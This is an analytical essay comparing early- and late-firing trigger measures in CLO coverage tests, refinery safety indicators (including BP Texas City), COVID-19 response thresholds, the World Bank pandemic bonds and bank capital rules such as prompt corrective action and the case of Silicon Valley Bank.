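In a later downturn in loan quality, *OC Triggers* (Gaon, 2023) counted 42 CLOs failing a junior test in early April 2023. The note gives no total, so we cannot calculate a failure rate. The median junior ratio for CLOs of large, widely traded loans was still 108.35%. Octus counted 11 CLOs with failures in 2026, which suggests that failures remained uncommon, but this is a running total for part of a year, whereas the 2023 figure is a snapshot.

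Some of the 2023 failures were by very small margins. One CLO had a class E ratio of 103.56% against a trigger level of 103.7%, and using interest to repay about $0.4m of its $297m of notes would have cured the failure. The rule that counts excess CCC loans at market price had reduced the adjusted value by $5m. Without that rule, the ratio would have been about 105.2% and the CLO would have passed.

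Another CLO failed its class E test in February 2023 and passed again in March. Its senior cushion rose from 0.98 to 4.16 percentage points in the same month. Loan repayments or trading probably contributed, since a quarter's diverted interest in the example CLO raises the senior ratio by only about 0.7 points. Other failures lasted much longer, and one CLO had been failing its class C test since August 2022.

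### Why the two records differ

Low trigger levels in the mortgage CDOs don't explain the difference between them and CLOs. Higher levels would have made the tests fail sooner, but two more years of diverted interest, at 2.2% of the pool a year, would have raised only about 4.5% of the pool. The amount of protection beneath the senior notes doesn't explain the difference either, because it was similar in both. Notes and equity below the AAA notes made up about 25% of CDOs of BBB bonds, and the layers below the notes that Loumioti and Vasvari class as senior made up 20% to 30% of CLOs.

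An earlier trigger could also have helped by stopping managers from buying more bonds. Many older CDOs replaced repaid bonds with ones issued in 2006 and 2007, which turned out to be among the worst. But CDOs issued in those two years made up almost two-thirds of the market by value, and a trigger in an existing deal can't stop a bank from setting up a new deal.

Cordell and colleagues expected CDOs without triggers to lose more, because cash would keep flowing to the equity and junior notes. They do not report finding this effect, and they give much more weight to the assets and the year of issue. Holding other features constant, a CDO issued in 2007 lost 47 percentage points more than one from 1999 or 2000.

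Downgrades were a slow measure. A test based on market prices might have detected the trouble in mortgage bonds earlier, but it would probably have given false alarms in CLOs, where many loans that had fallen in price later recovered. To choose between the two measures in 2005, a designer would have had to know which market would recover.

The type of asset seems to matter more. A BBB subprime bond is a thin slice of a large mortgage pool. On average, the A-rated bonds just above it began to lose money when mortgage losses reached 8% of the pool, and by then the BBB bonds were worthless. In early 2007, most forecasts of subprime losses were 3% to 5%. Losses of about 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast could therefore wipe out the BBB bonds. If those bonds failed together, the AAA notes of a CDO that held them would be worthless too. AAA notes backed directly by the mortgages could survive losses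 of five to eight times the forecast.

The rating agencies had assumed that the bonds would not fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and its senior notes are safe unless more than 25 fail. If the bonds fail independently, the chance that more than 25 fail is less than one in 100 billion. If they all fail or survive together, it is 5%. The expected loss on the pool is the same in both cases.

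Subprime bonds were much closer to the second case. Each mortgage pool already mixed loans from different parts of the country, so holding bonds from several pools added little variety. The loans in a pool were also made at about the same time. Many CDOs held the same bonds or took on their risk through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond fails. About 5,500 BBB subprime bonds appeared in CDOs almost 37,000 times. A typical CLO, by contrast, held 200 to 250 loans to companies in 20 to 25 industries.

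Correlation also leaves a trigger too little time to act. If nearly all the assets weaken at once, few fail early enough to give a warning, and the interest that the test would have diverted soon stops coming in.

The comparison is limited because the two markets differed in other ways. Loan prices recovered after 2008, for instance, and a longer slump would have tested CLOs harder. But the CDO losses were so large and fast that probably no trigger level would have protected the senior notes once the CDOs had bought these bonds.

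### How CLO managers stay above the trigger level

The CLO record also depends on how much managers influenced their own ratios. When a test fails, the manager has to stop buying new loans and can lose the junior fee. That fee averages about 0.4% of the pool, compared with about 0.17% for the senior fee. Loumioti and Vasvari looked for three ways managers might avoid failing a test, using data on 415 CLOs from 2008 to 2013.

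First, managers can value weak loans generously. The test counts defaulted loans and excess CCC loans at or below their market value, but many of these loans rarely trade. The manager asks dealers for bids and, if there are none, sets the value. Several CLOs often hold the same loan, so the study compared each CLO's valuation with the average that others reported for that loan in the same month. The valuations came from 3,726 reports by 145 CLOs.

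Managers can also sell loans that trade above face value and keep loans that have fallen in price but still count in full, which the study calls risk shifting. The third method is to sell loans to another CLO under the same management. About 90% of these sales were at or above the market price.

In the study's example, a CLO holds $100m of loans. After eight loans default and ten fall to CCC, its adjusted value is $92.05m. Its senior ratio is 134%, below the 136% trigger, and its junior ratio is 104%, below the 107% trigger. The manager then raises the valuations of the weak loans by $1.25m in total and sells ten other loans, with a face value of $10m, at their market price of $12m. The adjusted value rises to $95.3m and the ratios to 139% and 108%, so the CLO passes both tests. The sale adds $2m to the adjusted value because the test had counted the loans at $10m, but the CLO is no richer,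 since they were already worth $12m.

Loumioti and Vasvari classed a CLO as a near pass if its cushion was in the lowest quarter among CLOs that passed. When they recalculated the ratios without the higher valuations and the trading, about 88% of the near passes failed, compared with 26% of CLOs with middling cushions and 5% of those with the largest.

The 88% probably overstates the effect. It is based on the assumption that an honest manager would have sold every loan whose price had dropped, but the contract allows a CLO to keep such loans and count them at face value. When the researchers assumed that managers would keep them, the figure fell to 74%. A small deduction will also push more CLOs below the trigger level if they were already close to it, whatever their managers intended.

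The regressions partly address this problem by comparing CLOs with similar loans, ratings and ratios. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of the valuation measure raised the chance of a near pass by 5.2 percentage points, from an average of 28%. The same move on the risk-shifting measure raised it by 11.8 points, and on the measure of sales to related CLOs by 5.9 points. In a narrower comparison with CLOs that had just failed, the effects were 11 points for valuation, 10 for risk shifting and 6.5 for sales to related CLOs, but the evidence for the last two was weaker.

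Two findings suggest that managers were acting to pass the test. Generous valuations were associated with near passes only for loans that had not traded in the past six months, whose valuations were hard to check. In the five days before the reporting date, managers of near-pass CLOs also increased their sales of loans above face value by about 40%, significantly more than other managers. But Loumioti and Vasvari say they can't establish cause, because they don't fully observe managers' intentions.

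The valuations had very little effect on the ratios. The lower and upper quartiles differed by about 4.4% of face value, on loans that made up roughly 7% of the pool. That comes to 0.3% of the pool, which is enough to delay a CLO right at the trigger threshold from failing the test, but not enough to hide a serious decline. The researchers found no link between generous valuations and lower ratings or note prices later.

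Risk shifting did more harm. Near-pass CLOs in the upper quartile of risk shifting had senior ratios about 3% lower and junior ratios about 0.5% lower six months later than those in the lower quartile. The chance of a downgrade to one of their notes was about 11% higher. Investors seem to have noticed some of this, since the notes of CLOs that did more of this trading near a trigger level sold for less. The study does not cover noteholders' final returns.

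A trigger of this kind therefore loses some of its lead time when the margin is thinnest. It also gives a manager a reason to keep the worst loans and sell the best. Trustees could deal with most of the valuation problem by using the average value reported across CLOs, as the researchers did. The trading problem is harder to fix, because selling loans at a profit is part of what investors pay a manager to do. A higher trigger level would restore some of the lost time for senior investors, but it would leave more managers close to the trigger.

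### The case against early triggers

Raising the level has other drawbacks. A failed test makes a CLO repay debt and stop buying loans, often when loans are cheap. Suppose the CLO receives $10m of principal while sound loans trade at 80 cents on the dollar. The manager could buy loans with a face value of $12.5m, and if all were repaid in full, the CLO would gain $2.5m. After a failed test, the $10m repays class A instead. The equity investors lose the possible gain, and the junior noteholders may lose their income.

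Senior investors have less reason to favor the same purchase, because they would share in the losses if the cheap loans turned out to be bad, while most of the gain would go to the equity. Reinvesting can also make a pool worse, as it did when managers of older CDOs bought mortgage bonds in 2006 and 2007. If a trigger exists to protect the senior notes, the equity's lost gains are a consequence of that protection, and the investors agreed to this at the start.

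Diverting interest is also fairly mild, because the CLO doesn't have to sell any loans and junior payments can resume once the test passes. The diversion covers only part of a loss. Alter Domus' *Understanding the impact of excess interest on CLO portfolios* modelled a typical CLO and found that diverted interest offset about 6% to 14% of expected loan losses, averaging 11%. A higher trigger level would raise that share. The firm set the benchmark interest rate at zero, and at higher rates a CLO may have more interest to divert.

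But the action isn't fully reversible. The CLO can't reborrow what it has repaid to class A, and a junior noteholder who can't wait for the deferred interest may have to sell at a loss.

Selling the whole pool after an event of default does much more harm if the alarm is false. In *CDO Events of Default*, Banks and Tannin, researchers at the investment bank Bear Stearns, called such a sale extraordinarily unlikely. They pointed out that a CDO can cure an event of default, and that otherwise the noteholders decide what happens to the assets. Experience at first supported them. When high-yield bond defaults rose sharply between 1999 and 2003, several CDOs reached an event of default, but senior investors rarely sold. The Moody's analysts in GlobalCapital thought these investors expected to recover more by waiting than by selling in a depressed market.

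By March 2011, 213 of the 727 mortgage CDOs that Cordell and colleagues studied had closed. The 158 of these issued in 2006 or 2007 had lost more than 80% of their principal, so most of them must have ended in a sale of assets at a heavy loss. The closed CDOs lost 78% overall, compared with an expected 60% for those still running. Selling may not have caused the extra loss, because the worst deals tended to close first, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the assets and the year of issue. But they valued the surviving CDOs largely at March 2011 market prices, as if those had been sold too, so the comparison can't show how much investors would have recovered by holding the bonds to the end.

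Moody's had long opposed using downgrades to trigger an event of default, though it supported using them in coverage tests. Underwriters often included the default triggers anyway, reportedly to satisfy senior investors. Moody's had the better argument, because a downgrade is an uncertain sign of loss. That is enough to justify holding back some junior interest, which can be made up later, but the contract should require stronger evidence, such as missed payments, before anyone sells the whole pool.

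## Leading and lagging measures in industrial safety and epidemics

The triggers in mortgage deals tracked the kind of loss that investors feared, but BP judged the danger of an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, largely by the rate at which workers got hurt. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), puts the refinery's injury rate before the explosion at a third of the industry average.

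### What the injury rate could not show

Most injuries at a refinery come from falls, vehicles and other everyday hazards that hurt one person at a time. Leaks, fires and explosions have different causes, such as corroded pipes and broken instruments, and are too rare to affect the injury rate much in an ordinary year. A campaign about ladders and seat belts can therefore lower the injury rate while the pipes continue to corrode.

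Even deaths had little effect on the injury rate. The official US rate excludes them, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. In July 2004, two months after a contractor died in a fall, the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that their injury rate was the best ever. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might also be a record.

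Other figures were getting worse. Material escaped from the Texas City refinery's equipment 399 times in 2002, 493 times in 2003 and 607 times in 2004, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by James Baker. If leaks happen independently, two years with the same underlying rate would typically differ by about 30, and each of these rises was about three times that. BP recorded the leaks but didn't use the counts to manage the refinery.

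The refinery also had a target of completing 90% of its process-safety tasks on time. It completed 95% on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the figure had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003.

A third measure, overdue equipment inspections, would have been misleading, although it is a standard leading measure. The refinery's total fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004, while leaks rose by half. The total mixed very different kinds of equipment, and BP's records did not cover the same kinds every year. Overdue tests of pressure safety valves fell steeply, but overdue tank inspections rose from 9 to 342 in the last year. The total can also be low because inspections are scheduled too rarely. The Baker panel doubted the figures from BP's Cherry Point refinery because they showed almost no overdue inspections, and its consultants found that the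 refinery didn't test relief valves often enough.

The triggers on the equipment that exploded also failed. Operators were restarting a 170-foot tower whose level instrument could read only a five-foot span near the bottom. A backup alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but didn't. For more than three hours the operators pumped in flammable liquid without letting any out, while the instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack into the open air, where the vapour ignited. The alarm was set low enough to give plenty of time, but once it failed, nothing else on the tower could show how close the liquid was to the top.

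Before this accident, the liquid had risen too high in most start-ups of the tower, and the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated them.

The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents, and that other companies relied on injury rates too. The CSB found the same fault in OSHA, the federal safety regulator, which used injury rates to choose many of its inspections. From 1995 until the Texas City explosion in 2005, federal OSHA carried out no planned comprehensive process-safety inspections at refineries. OSHA had recognised the problem in 1990, after an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant. EHS Today's *CSB critical lessons from 2005 BP Texas City refinery explosion ignored* reports that the CSB found BP and its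 drilling contractor were still focusing on injuries before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

### Paired indicators and four tiers

In 2006, the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published HSG254, a guide to developing better safety indicators. It describes a plant's defences as a row of barriers with holes in them, and an accident as an event that passes through a hole in every barrier. Companies following the guide choose one leading and one lagging indicator for each barrier.

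The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, gives examples from the guide. For critical alarms, a leading indicator might be the share of alarm tests that technicians finish on schedule, and a lagging one the number of alarms that fail. Each indicator is easier to interpret alongside the other. If technicians do every test on time and alarms still fail in use, the tests don't detect the fault or are too far apart. If tests are late but no alarm has failed in use, the plant may not have needed its alarms lately.

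In the United States, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute to help develop a standard set of indicators. The result, API RP 754, appeared in 2010 and has four tiers, which run from the most lagging to the most leading:

| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a large set amount | 500 kg of flammable gas escapes within an hour |
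| 2 | Smaller releases | 50 kg escapes within an hour |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Liquid in a tower rises above its safe limit |
| 4 | The work that keeps the barriers sound | The share of safety tasks finished on time |

Tiers 1 and 2 have common definitions, so companies can compare their results. Each site chooses most of its own measures for tiers 3 and 4. Kerin explains in *Lead Process Safety Metrics* that companies began with lagging measures because these are easier to monitor and analyse.

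Under this scheme, Texas City had warnings in at least two tiers before the explosion. The high liquid levels belong in tier 3 and the unfinished safety tasks in tier 4.

### Whether the label matters

Hopkins argues that people spend too much effort deciding which measures are leading. He shows that the guide HSG254 is inconsistent. Its definition makes an alarm failure during a routine test a leading indicator, but one of its examples of a lagging indicator includes such failures. He says the Baker panel sometimes blamed BP for using lagging measures, when the fault was that those measures tracked the wrong hazard. The panel's main recommendation was itself a lagging measure, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries.

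In his view, a measure is useful if the events it counts happen often enough for a change in their rate to show. This depends on how much of an industry is counted. A regulator can follow deaths across a whole country, but a single site may go years without one. Texas City had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, or about 0.8 a year. Three workers died in 2004, but even at a constant rate, a year with three or more deaths would occur by chance about once in 23 years. The deaths needed to be investigated, but the leak count could show that the refinery was getting more dangerous, and the death count alone could not.

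Hopkins starts with failures in use, such as leaks, and moves back to test results and then to safety activities only when failures are too rare to count. He also worries that a manager whose bonus depends on the number of people trained can shorten the course in good conscience, whereas understating equipment failures takes some dishonesty. Texas City's record partly supports him, but the completion of safety tasks there got worse once the bonus no longer depended on it, so performance on an activity measure can also decline when no reward is attached.

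*Safety Science* printed replies alongside his paper. In one, *The causal relation between lead and lag indicators* (2009), Johnny Dyreborg defended the distinction because it makes a company state which activity is supposed to prevent which failure. The company can then check whether improving one reduces the other. Other papers have tried to classify near misses. *An Update On the Use of Process Safety Leading Indicators* classes them as lagging, since they are actual events, but considers them good signs of conditions that could cause something worse. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* treats a near miss as an unwanted outcome of a failed barrier, and argues that companies undervalue lagging indicators.

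Hopkins has the better argument if the aim is to judge whether a plant is well run. But a trigger also has to fire in time, and counting frequent events doesn't guarantee that. In a large epidemic, deaths are frequent enough to give a steady rate, but a trigger based on them would fire too late to keep hospitals from filling up.

### Do leading indicators predict accidents?

The largest body of evidence concerns ordinary injuries. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) combined 203 samples covering 186,440 people. Workers who faced more hazards had worse safety outcomes, and those in a supportive environment had better ones. But these are correlations, and many surveys ask about working conditions and past accidents at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

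Studies that look at the order of events are less encouraging. Jeremy Beus and colleagues, in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), compared studies that surveyed attitudes to safety before the injuries with studies that surveyed them afterwards. Injuries predicted later attitudes better than attitudes predicted later injuries. Helen Lingard and colleagues, in *Leading or Lagging?* (2017), followed the safety indicators of one large construction project over five years. The supposedly leading indicators moved both before and after changes in the injury rate. A likely reason is that managers hold more inspections and safety talks after somebody gets hurt, which could lead an analyst to mistake the talks for a cause of injuries.

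It is close to impossible to test directly whether indicators predict major accidents. Suppose a refinery with good indicators has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and one with bad indicators has twice that chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 23,500 refinery-years in each group. The United States has around 130 refineries, so the study would take about 360 years. A study of leaks would need only about five refinery-years in each group if refineries with good indicators averaged five leaks a year and those with bad indicators averaged ten.

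This is a strong practical reason to calibrate leading indicators against leaks, but the researcher still has to assume that whatever prevents leaks also prevents explosions. That assumption is much more plausible for leaks than for falls and car accidents, although small leaks and large explosions share only some of their causes.

### Austin's hospital admissions trigger

An epidemic allows a better comparison, because one wave shows up in several measures in turn. People catch the infection, some search the internet for their symptoms, and some test positive. A few enter hospital, fewer need intensive care, and some die. A city can act on any of these measures.

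In the spring of 2020, Austin, Texas, chose hospital admissions as the trigger for bringing back restrictions after the first COVID-19 lockdown. Positive tests would have given an earlier signal. But Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* that test results often arrived days or weeks late, and that the count depended on how many people could get a test. A city that doubles its testing may find many more cases even if infections have not increased. Admissions depend much less on testing and are closely tied to hospital capacity, the limit Austin cared about.

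The later a measure responds, the lower its trigger has to be. Suppose that a city's hospitals can cope with 200 new patients a day, that admissions double every week, and that a stay-at-home order takes ten days to slow them. To keep admissions within capacity, the city has to issue the order when they reach about 74 a day. If it uses a seven-day average, which runs three days behind, the trigger drops to about 55. If it relies on occupied intensive-care beds, which might respond a week later than admissions, it has to act when only 19% of those beds are full, and few politicians would close a city with so many beds free.

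Daniel Duque, David Morton and colleagues set the real level by simulation in *Timing Social Distancing to Avert Unmanageable COVID-19 Hospital Surges* (2020). They modelled the city's epidemic with random variation and tried different levels of daily admissions as the trigger for a lockdown. They looked for the rule that kept patients within hospital capacity with the fewest days of lockdown.

If relaxing restrictions increased the risk of infection sixfold, Austin would spend 135 days in lockdown by September 2021 under the best rule, with a 90% range of 126 to 141 days. Hospitals would not overflow, but an expected 2,929 people would die. The trigger was set to protect hospital capacity, so it allowed as many infections as the hospitals could handle. A city that instead set a limit on deaths would need a lower trigger level and more days of lockdown. The 15-day range looks too narrow for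 a forecast because it covers random variation within the model but not the chance that the sixfold assumption was wrong.

Haoxiang Yang, Özge Sürer and colleagues extended the method to several stages of restriction in *Design of COVID-19 Staged Alert Systems to Ensure Healthcare Capacity with Minimal Closures* (2021). Their triggers kept intensive care within capacity with high probability and minimized the time spent in the strictest stages. They compared their triggers with France's thresholds for intensive-care occupancy and with a popular indicator for reopening schools and businesses. The alternatives either imposed more restriction than necessary or started the strict stages too late to prevent a catastrophic surge.

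In the simulations, reaching the trigger always led to the action. Austin reached its highest stage in December 2020, but the governor's orders overrode local ones, so the city could mostly only recommend the measures that were enforced in the simulations. When it tried to stop restaurants from serving diners late at night over the New Year weekend, the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order. A recommendation slows admissions less than a lockdown does and takes longer to work, so it needs a lower trigger level.

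### The CDC's Community Levels

In February 2022, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began basing its mask advice mainly on the strain on hospitals, a later measure than the cases and positive tests it had used before. Its new COVID-19 Community Levels rated each county low, medium or high. A county with fewer than 200 new cases per 100,000 people in a week was rated high at 20 weekly hospital admissions per 100,000, or when COVID-19 patients filled 15% of hospital beds. At 200 or more cases, the thresholds were 10 admissions or 10% of beds.

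The change made sense because vaccines and earlier infections had weakened the link between cases and severe illness. But masks worn today prevent deaths some weeks from now, so a useful level has to be high while those deaths can still be prevented. In *Evaluating the Performance of Centers for Disease Control and Prevention COVID-19 Community Levels as Leading Indicators of COVID-19 Mortality* (2022), Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski checked how well the levels in states and counties predicted high death rates three weeks later, and compared them with alternative indicators.

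*Adaptive Metrics for an Evolving Pandemic* (2023), which they wrote with Laura Hatfield, extended this work and concluded that risk measures such as the Community Levels had not reliably predicted the outcomes that mattered. Fixed thresholds were a large part of the problem. Suppose 20 admissions are followed by four deaths in one wave but only two in the next, because more people are immune. A threshold of 20 admissions now triggers when half as many deaths are expected. If a new variant is deadlier, the same threshold triggers too late.

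Their remedy was to re-estimate the threshold regularly from recent data, after asking policymakers how much worse they consider a missed wave than a false alarm. These moving thresholds predicted deaths and intensive-care use better than fixed ones. Admissions alone did as well as admissions, cases and occupied beds combined, which supports Austin's choice of measure. But the public can't learn a threshold that keeps changing, and officials who may adjust it at any time could do so to avoid an unpopular decision. Publishing the formula in advance would mostly solve the second problem.

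### Signals from internet searches

Earlier measures come with more false alarms. Stolerman and colleagues counted them for a system that used internet searches by the public and by doctors, Twitter posts, and outbreaks in nearby places to predict COVID-19 outbreaks in 97 US counties between January 2020 and January 2022. They defined an outbreak as starting when they could be 95% confident that each infected person was, on average, infecting more than one other. They trained their methods on the first outbreak in each county and tested them on 367 later ones. They counted an alarm as early if it came up to six weeks before an outbreak started, and late if it came up to two weeks after.

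| Method | Early warnings | Late warnings | Missed outbreaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weekly rise in cases | 337 | 1 | 6 | 617 |
| Searches for "How long does covid last?" | 237 | 30 | 75 | 374 |
| Combined digital signals | 213 | 37 | 26 | 114 |

The remaining outbreaks include some where the alarm sounded in the same week. For the combined method, they also include 61 where it almost sounded.

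The crudest rule, which raised an alarm whenever cases increased from one week to the next, gave by far the most early warnings, preceding 92% of outbreaks. But the six-week window for counting early warnings is so generous that a rule firing at random in one week out of three would precede 91%. The crude rule also raised 617 false alarms.

Choosing the crude rule over the combined signals would give 124 more early warnings and 503 more false alarms, or about four more false alarms for each extra warning. A health department that only wants to know when to check its stock of tests might accept that. One that would close schools in response should prefer the combined method, although it gave early warning of only 58% of outbreaks. The researchers also preferred it, because frequent false alarms lead people to ignore warnings.

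The meaning of search data also changes when people search for new reasons. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reports that Google's attempt to track influenza from searches overestimated doctor visits for flu-like illness in 100 of 108 weeks. People may search for symptoms because they are ill or because the news has frightened them, and the balance between the two shifts from season to season.

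For diseases that vaccination normally controls, researchers have tried to act even earlier, using the rising variance and autocorrelation that can precede a tipping point. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, simulated measles in a population of 500,000. Vaccination fell until the disease could spread in 100 runs and stayed high in another 100. With a perfect diagnostic test, the best statistic separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

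Real tests are sometimes wrong, and rubella causes a similar rash. When a test was 90% accurate and the background illness was seven times as common as measles, the statistics worked as well as before if that illness stayed steady, but none scored more than 0.05 away from chance if it came in waves, as rubella does. With those numbers, about 44% of positive results come from people who don't have measles, so a wave of rubella looks like the start of a measles epidemic. A better test, or checking positive results for rubella, would help more here than a better statistic.

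### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

All these triggers prompt action by a government, which can reverse its decision. The World Bank's pandemic bonds instead transferred money between parties with opposing interests, and their designers chose a measure that responds much later.

The Bank issued $320m of the bonds in 2017 and arranged another $105m of cover through swaps, contracts with a similar effect. Investors received high interest, 11.1 percentage points above the benchmark rate on the riskier class. If a severe outbreak met the conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, which the Bank would pass on to poor countries. Germany, Japan and other donors helped pay for the scheme.

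For most of the diseases covered, the conditions required at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 of them in a second country. For coronavirus, 12 weeks also had to have passed since the outbreak began, and cases had to be still increasing. An outside modelling firm did the calculation from the World Health Organization's reports.

The new coronavirus had killed 250 people in China by the beginning of February 2020 and 20 in Iran by the end of that month. The 12 weeks ran until late March. Confirmed cases worldwide rose from about 82,000 to 750,000 between late February and the end of March. The firm found that the outbreak had met every condition on 31 March, and the Bank announced the result on 17 April. Holders of the riskier bonds lost everything, and holders of the safer ones lost a sixth of their money. The Bank divided the $195.84m payout among 64 countries, an average of about $3m each.

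Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had predicted this sort of failure in *Pandemic Bonds: Designed to Fail in Ebola* (2019). An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because hardly anybody died of it in a second country. Jonas argued that money does little good once an outbreak has grown large, and that donors should have funded surveillance and early response instead. Delay matters because an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks.

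The bonds' defenders reply that nobody will invest unless the trigger is verifiable. Investors can't recover their principal if the outbreak fades, so they need a count that neither they nor the Bank can influence, and confirmed deaths are harder to dispute than suspected cases. The Bank also claimed that the scheme would have released $100m for the West African Ebola epidemic as early as July 2014, about three months before large sums arrived.

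This defence justifies public data and an outside calculation, but not the 12-week wait. Twenty deaths in a second country are as easy to verify in week 8 as in week 12. The wait made a payout less likely, which presumably let the donors buy the cover for less. They got roughly the protection they paid for, which was against large, slow outbreaks that had already spread.

The Bank's scheme also had a cash window, funded directly by donors, that could pay on weaker evidence. The window sent tens of millions of dollars to the Congo for Ebola while the bonds paid nothing. Donors can accept a false alarm more easily than investors can, since the money still goes to a country with an outbreak. In 2020 the Bank dropped plans for a second bond issue.

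## Bank triggers: accounting ratios against market prices

Like the designers of the pandemic bonds, bank regulators find that the measures that are hardest to dispute tend to move last. US regulators rely mainly on capital, the value of a bank's assets minus its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures deposits. In 1991 Congress required regulators to act on capital, after critics had blamed them for responding too slowly and too gently to the savings and loan crisis.

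### Prompt corrective action

The rules, known as prompt corrective action, sort banks into five categories:

| Category | Total capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
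| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulators can also dismiss directors and managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank enters the last category when its tangible equity is 2% of its assets or less. Total capital and common equity are percentages of risk-weighted assets, which count safe assets at less than their full value, while the leverage ratio uses all assets at full value. A bank has to meet every ratio to stay in the top two categories, so one with 9% total capital but a leverage ratio of 3.5% is undercapitalised. Regulators added the common-equity test after the 2008 crisis. The other levels already appear in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

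Capital lags because a bank's accounts record a loss after it has become likely. Suppose a bank has $6m of capital and $100m of assets, including a $10m loan to a builder. House prices fall, the builder struggles, and the loan would now fetch only $5m. At that price the bank has $1m of capital, about 1% of its assets, which would put it in the lowest category. But until it writes the loan down, its accounts still show a leverage ratio of 6%, and it counts as well capitalised. In 2008, US accounting rules required banks to wait until a loss was probable before recording it. Banks now have to estimate lifetime losses when they make a loan, which shortens the delay but relies on the bank's own forecast.

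### What happened to the banks that failed

The 2008 crisis was the first real test of the rules. According to GAO, 569 banks fell into the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without ever being undercapitalised. Few of the triggers look like false alarms, since only 30 of the 569 banks were open and off the regulators' lists of troubled banks at the end of the period, and another 46 had closed or merged at little or no cost to the insurance fund.

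But the triggers fired too late. All 270 failures cost the fund money, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that did not go through the process. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' condition, the process seemed to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but this could have been due to chance. Nearly half the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, and 108 of the 270 were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when they first triggered the rules.

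If a bank closes with 2% equity and its assets are worth their book value, the fund loses nothing. A loss of 27.7% suggests that the accounts overstated what the assets would fetch by about 30% of their value. Part of that gap comes from the failure, because buyers pay less for a failed bank's assets. Even so, doubling the closure level to 4% would add only two percentage points of margin against an error many times larger. The main benefit would be starting the process sooner.

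Other measures moved earlier. GAO found that a one-standard-deviation rise in overdue and other bad loans increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. A model that combined several such measures gave the banks that failed without being undercapitalised an average 20% chance of failure, compared with 3% for healthy banks. GAO took its measures from 1990s research, but it seems to have fitted the model to the same crisis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

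Regulators also had 82.5% of 252 failed banks on a watch list in the two years before they failed, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. But no rule required anyone to act on a listing. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received their first enforcement action in the last 180 days before failure.

GAO recommended that regulators consider additional, earlier triggers. Earlier triggers make sense for mild actions such as stopping dividends, but a watch list is a poor basis for closing banks. The official list of problem banks had 860 names in the third quarter of 2010, but only 157 banks failed that year.

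The figures on failed banks also leave out a possible benefit of the rules, which is that some banks may raise capital to stay clear of the trigger. Officials told GAO that many banks hold more than the required minimum for this reason.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 without missing a capital requirement. Its deposits had grown quickly during the technology boom, and it had put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates reduced their value by about 6%. The bank classed most of them as "held to maturity", which let it leave the losses out of its capital as long as it didn't sell the bonds.

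| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2021 | The share price peaks |
| End of 2021 | Unrealised losses on held-to-maturity bonds are $1.3bn |
| April 2022 | Investors' bets against the shares begin to rise |
| June 2022 | The Federal Reserve puts the parent company on a watch list |
| August 2022 | Supervisors cut the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3, on a scale where 5 is worst |
| 7 November 2022 | A quarterly filing reveals unrealised losses as large as the parent's $15.8bn of equity |
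| End of 2022 | The losses are $15.2bn, and the parent's common-equity ratio is 12.1% |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8bn loss on a bond sale and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw $42bn and the shares fall 60% |
| 10 March 2023 | Depositors ask for another $100bn, and California's regulator closes the bank |

Most of these dates and figures come from *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, and the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. Fortune (2023) describes the November filing, and MUFG's *A closer look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports the fall in the shares.

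The bank's capital ratio gave no warning. At 12%, it was above the 10% average for comparable banks. Deposits gave one day's warning. Customers asked to withdraw $142bn over two days, or 86% of all deposits, so no response that started once the run began could have saved the bank.
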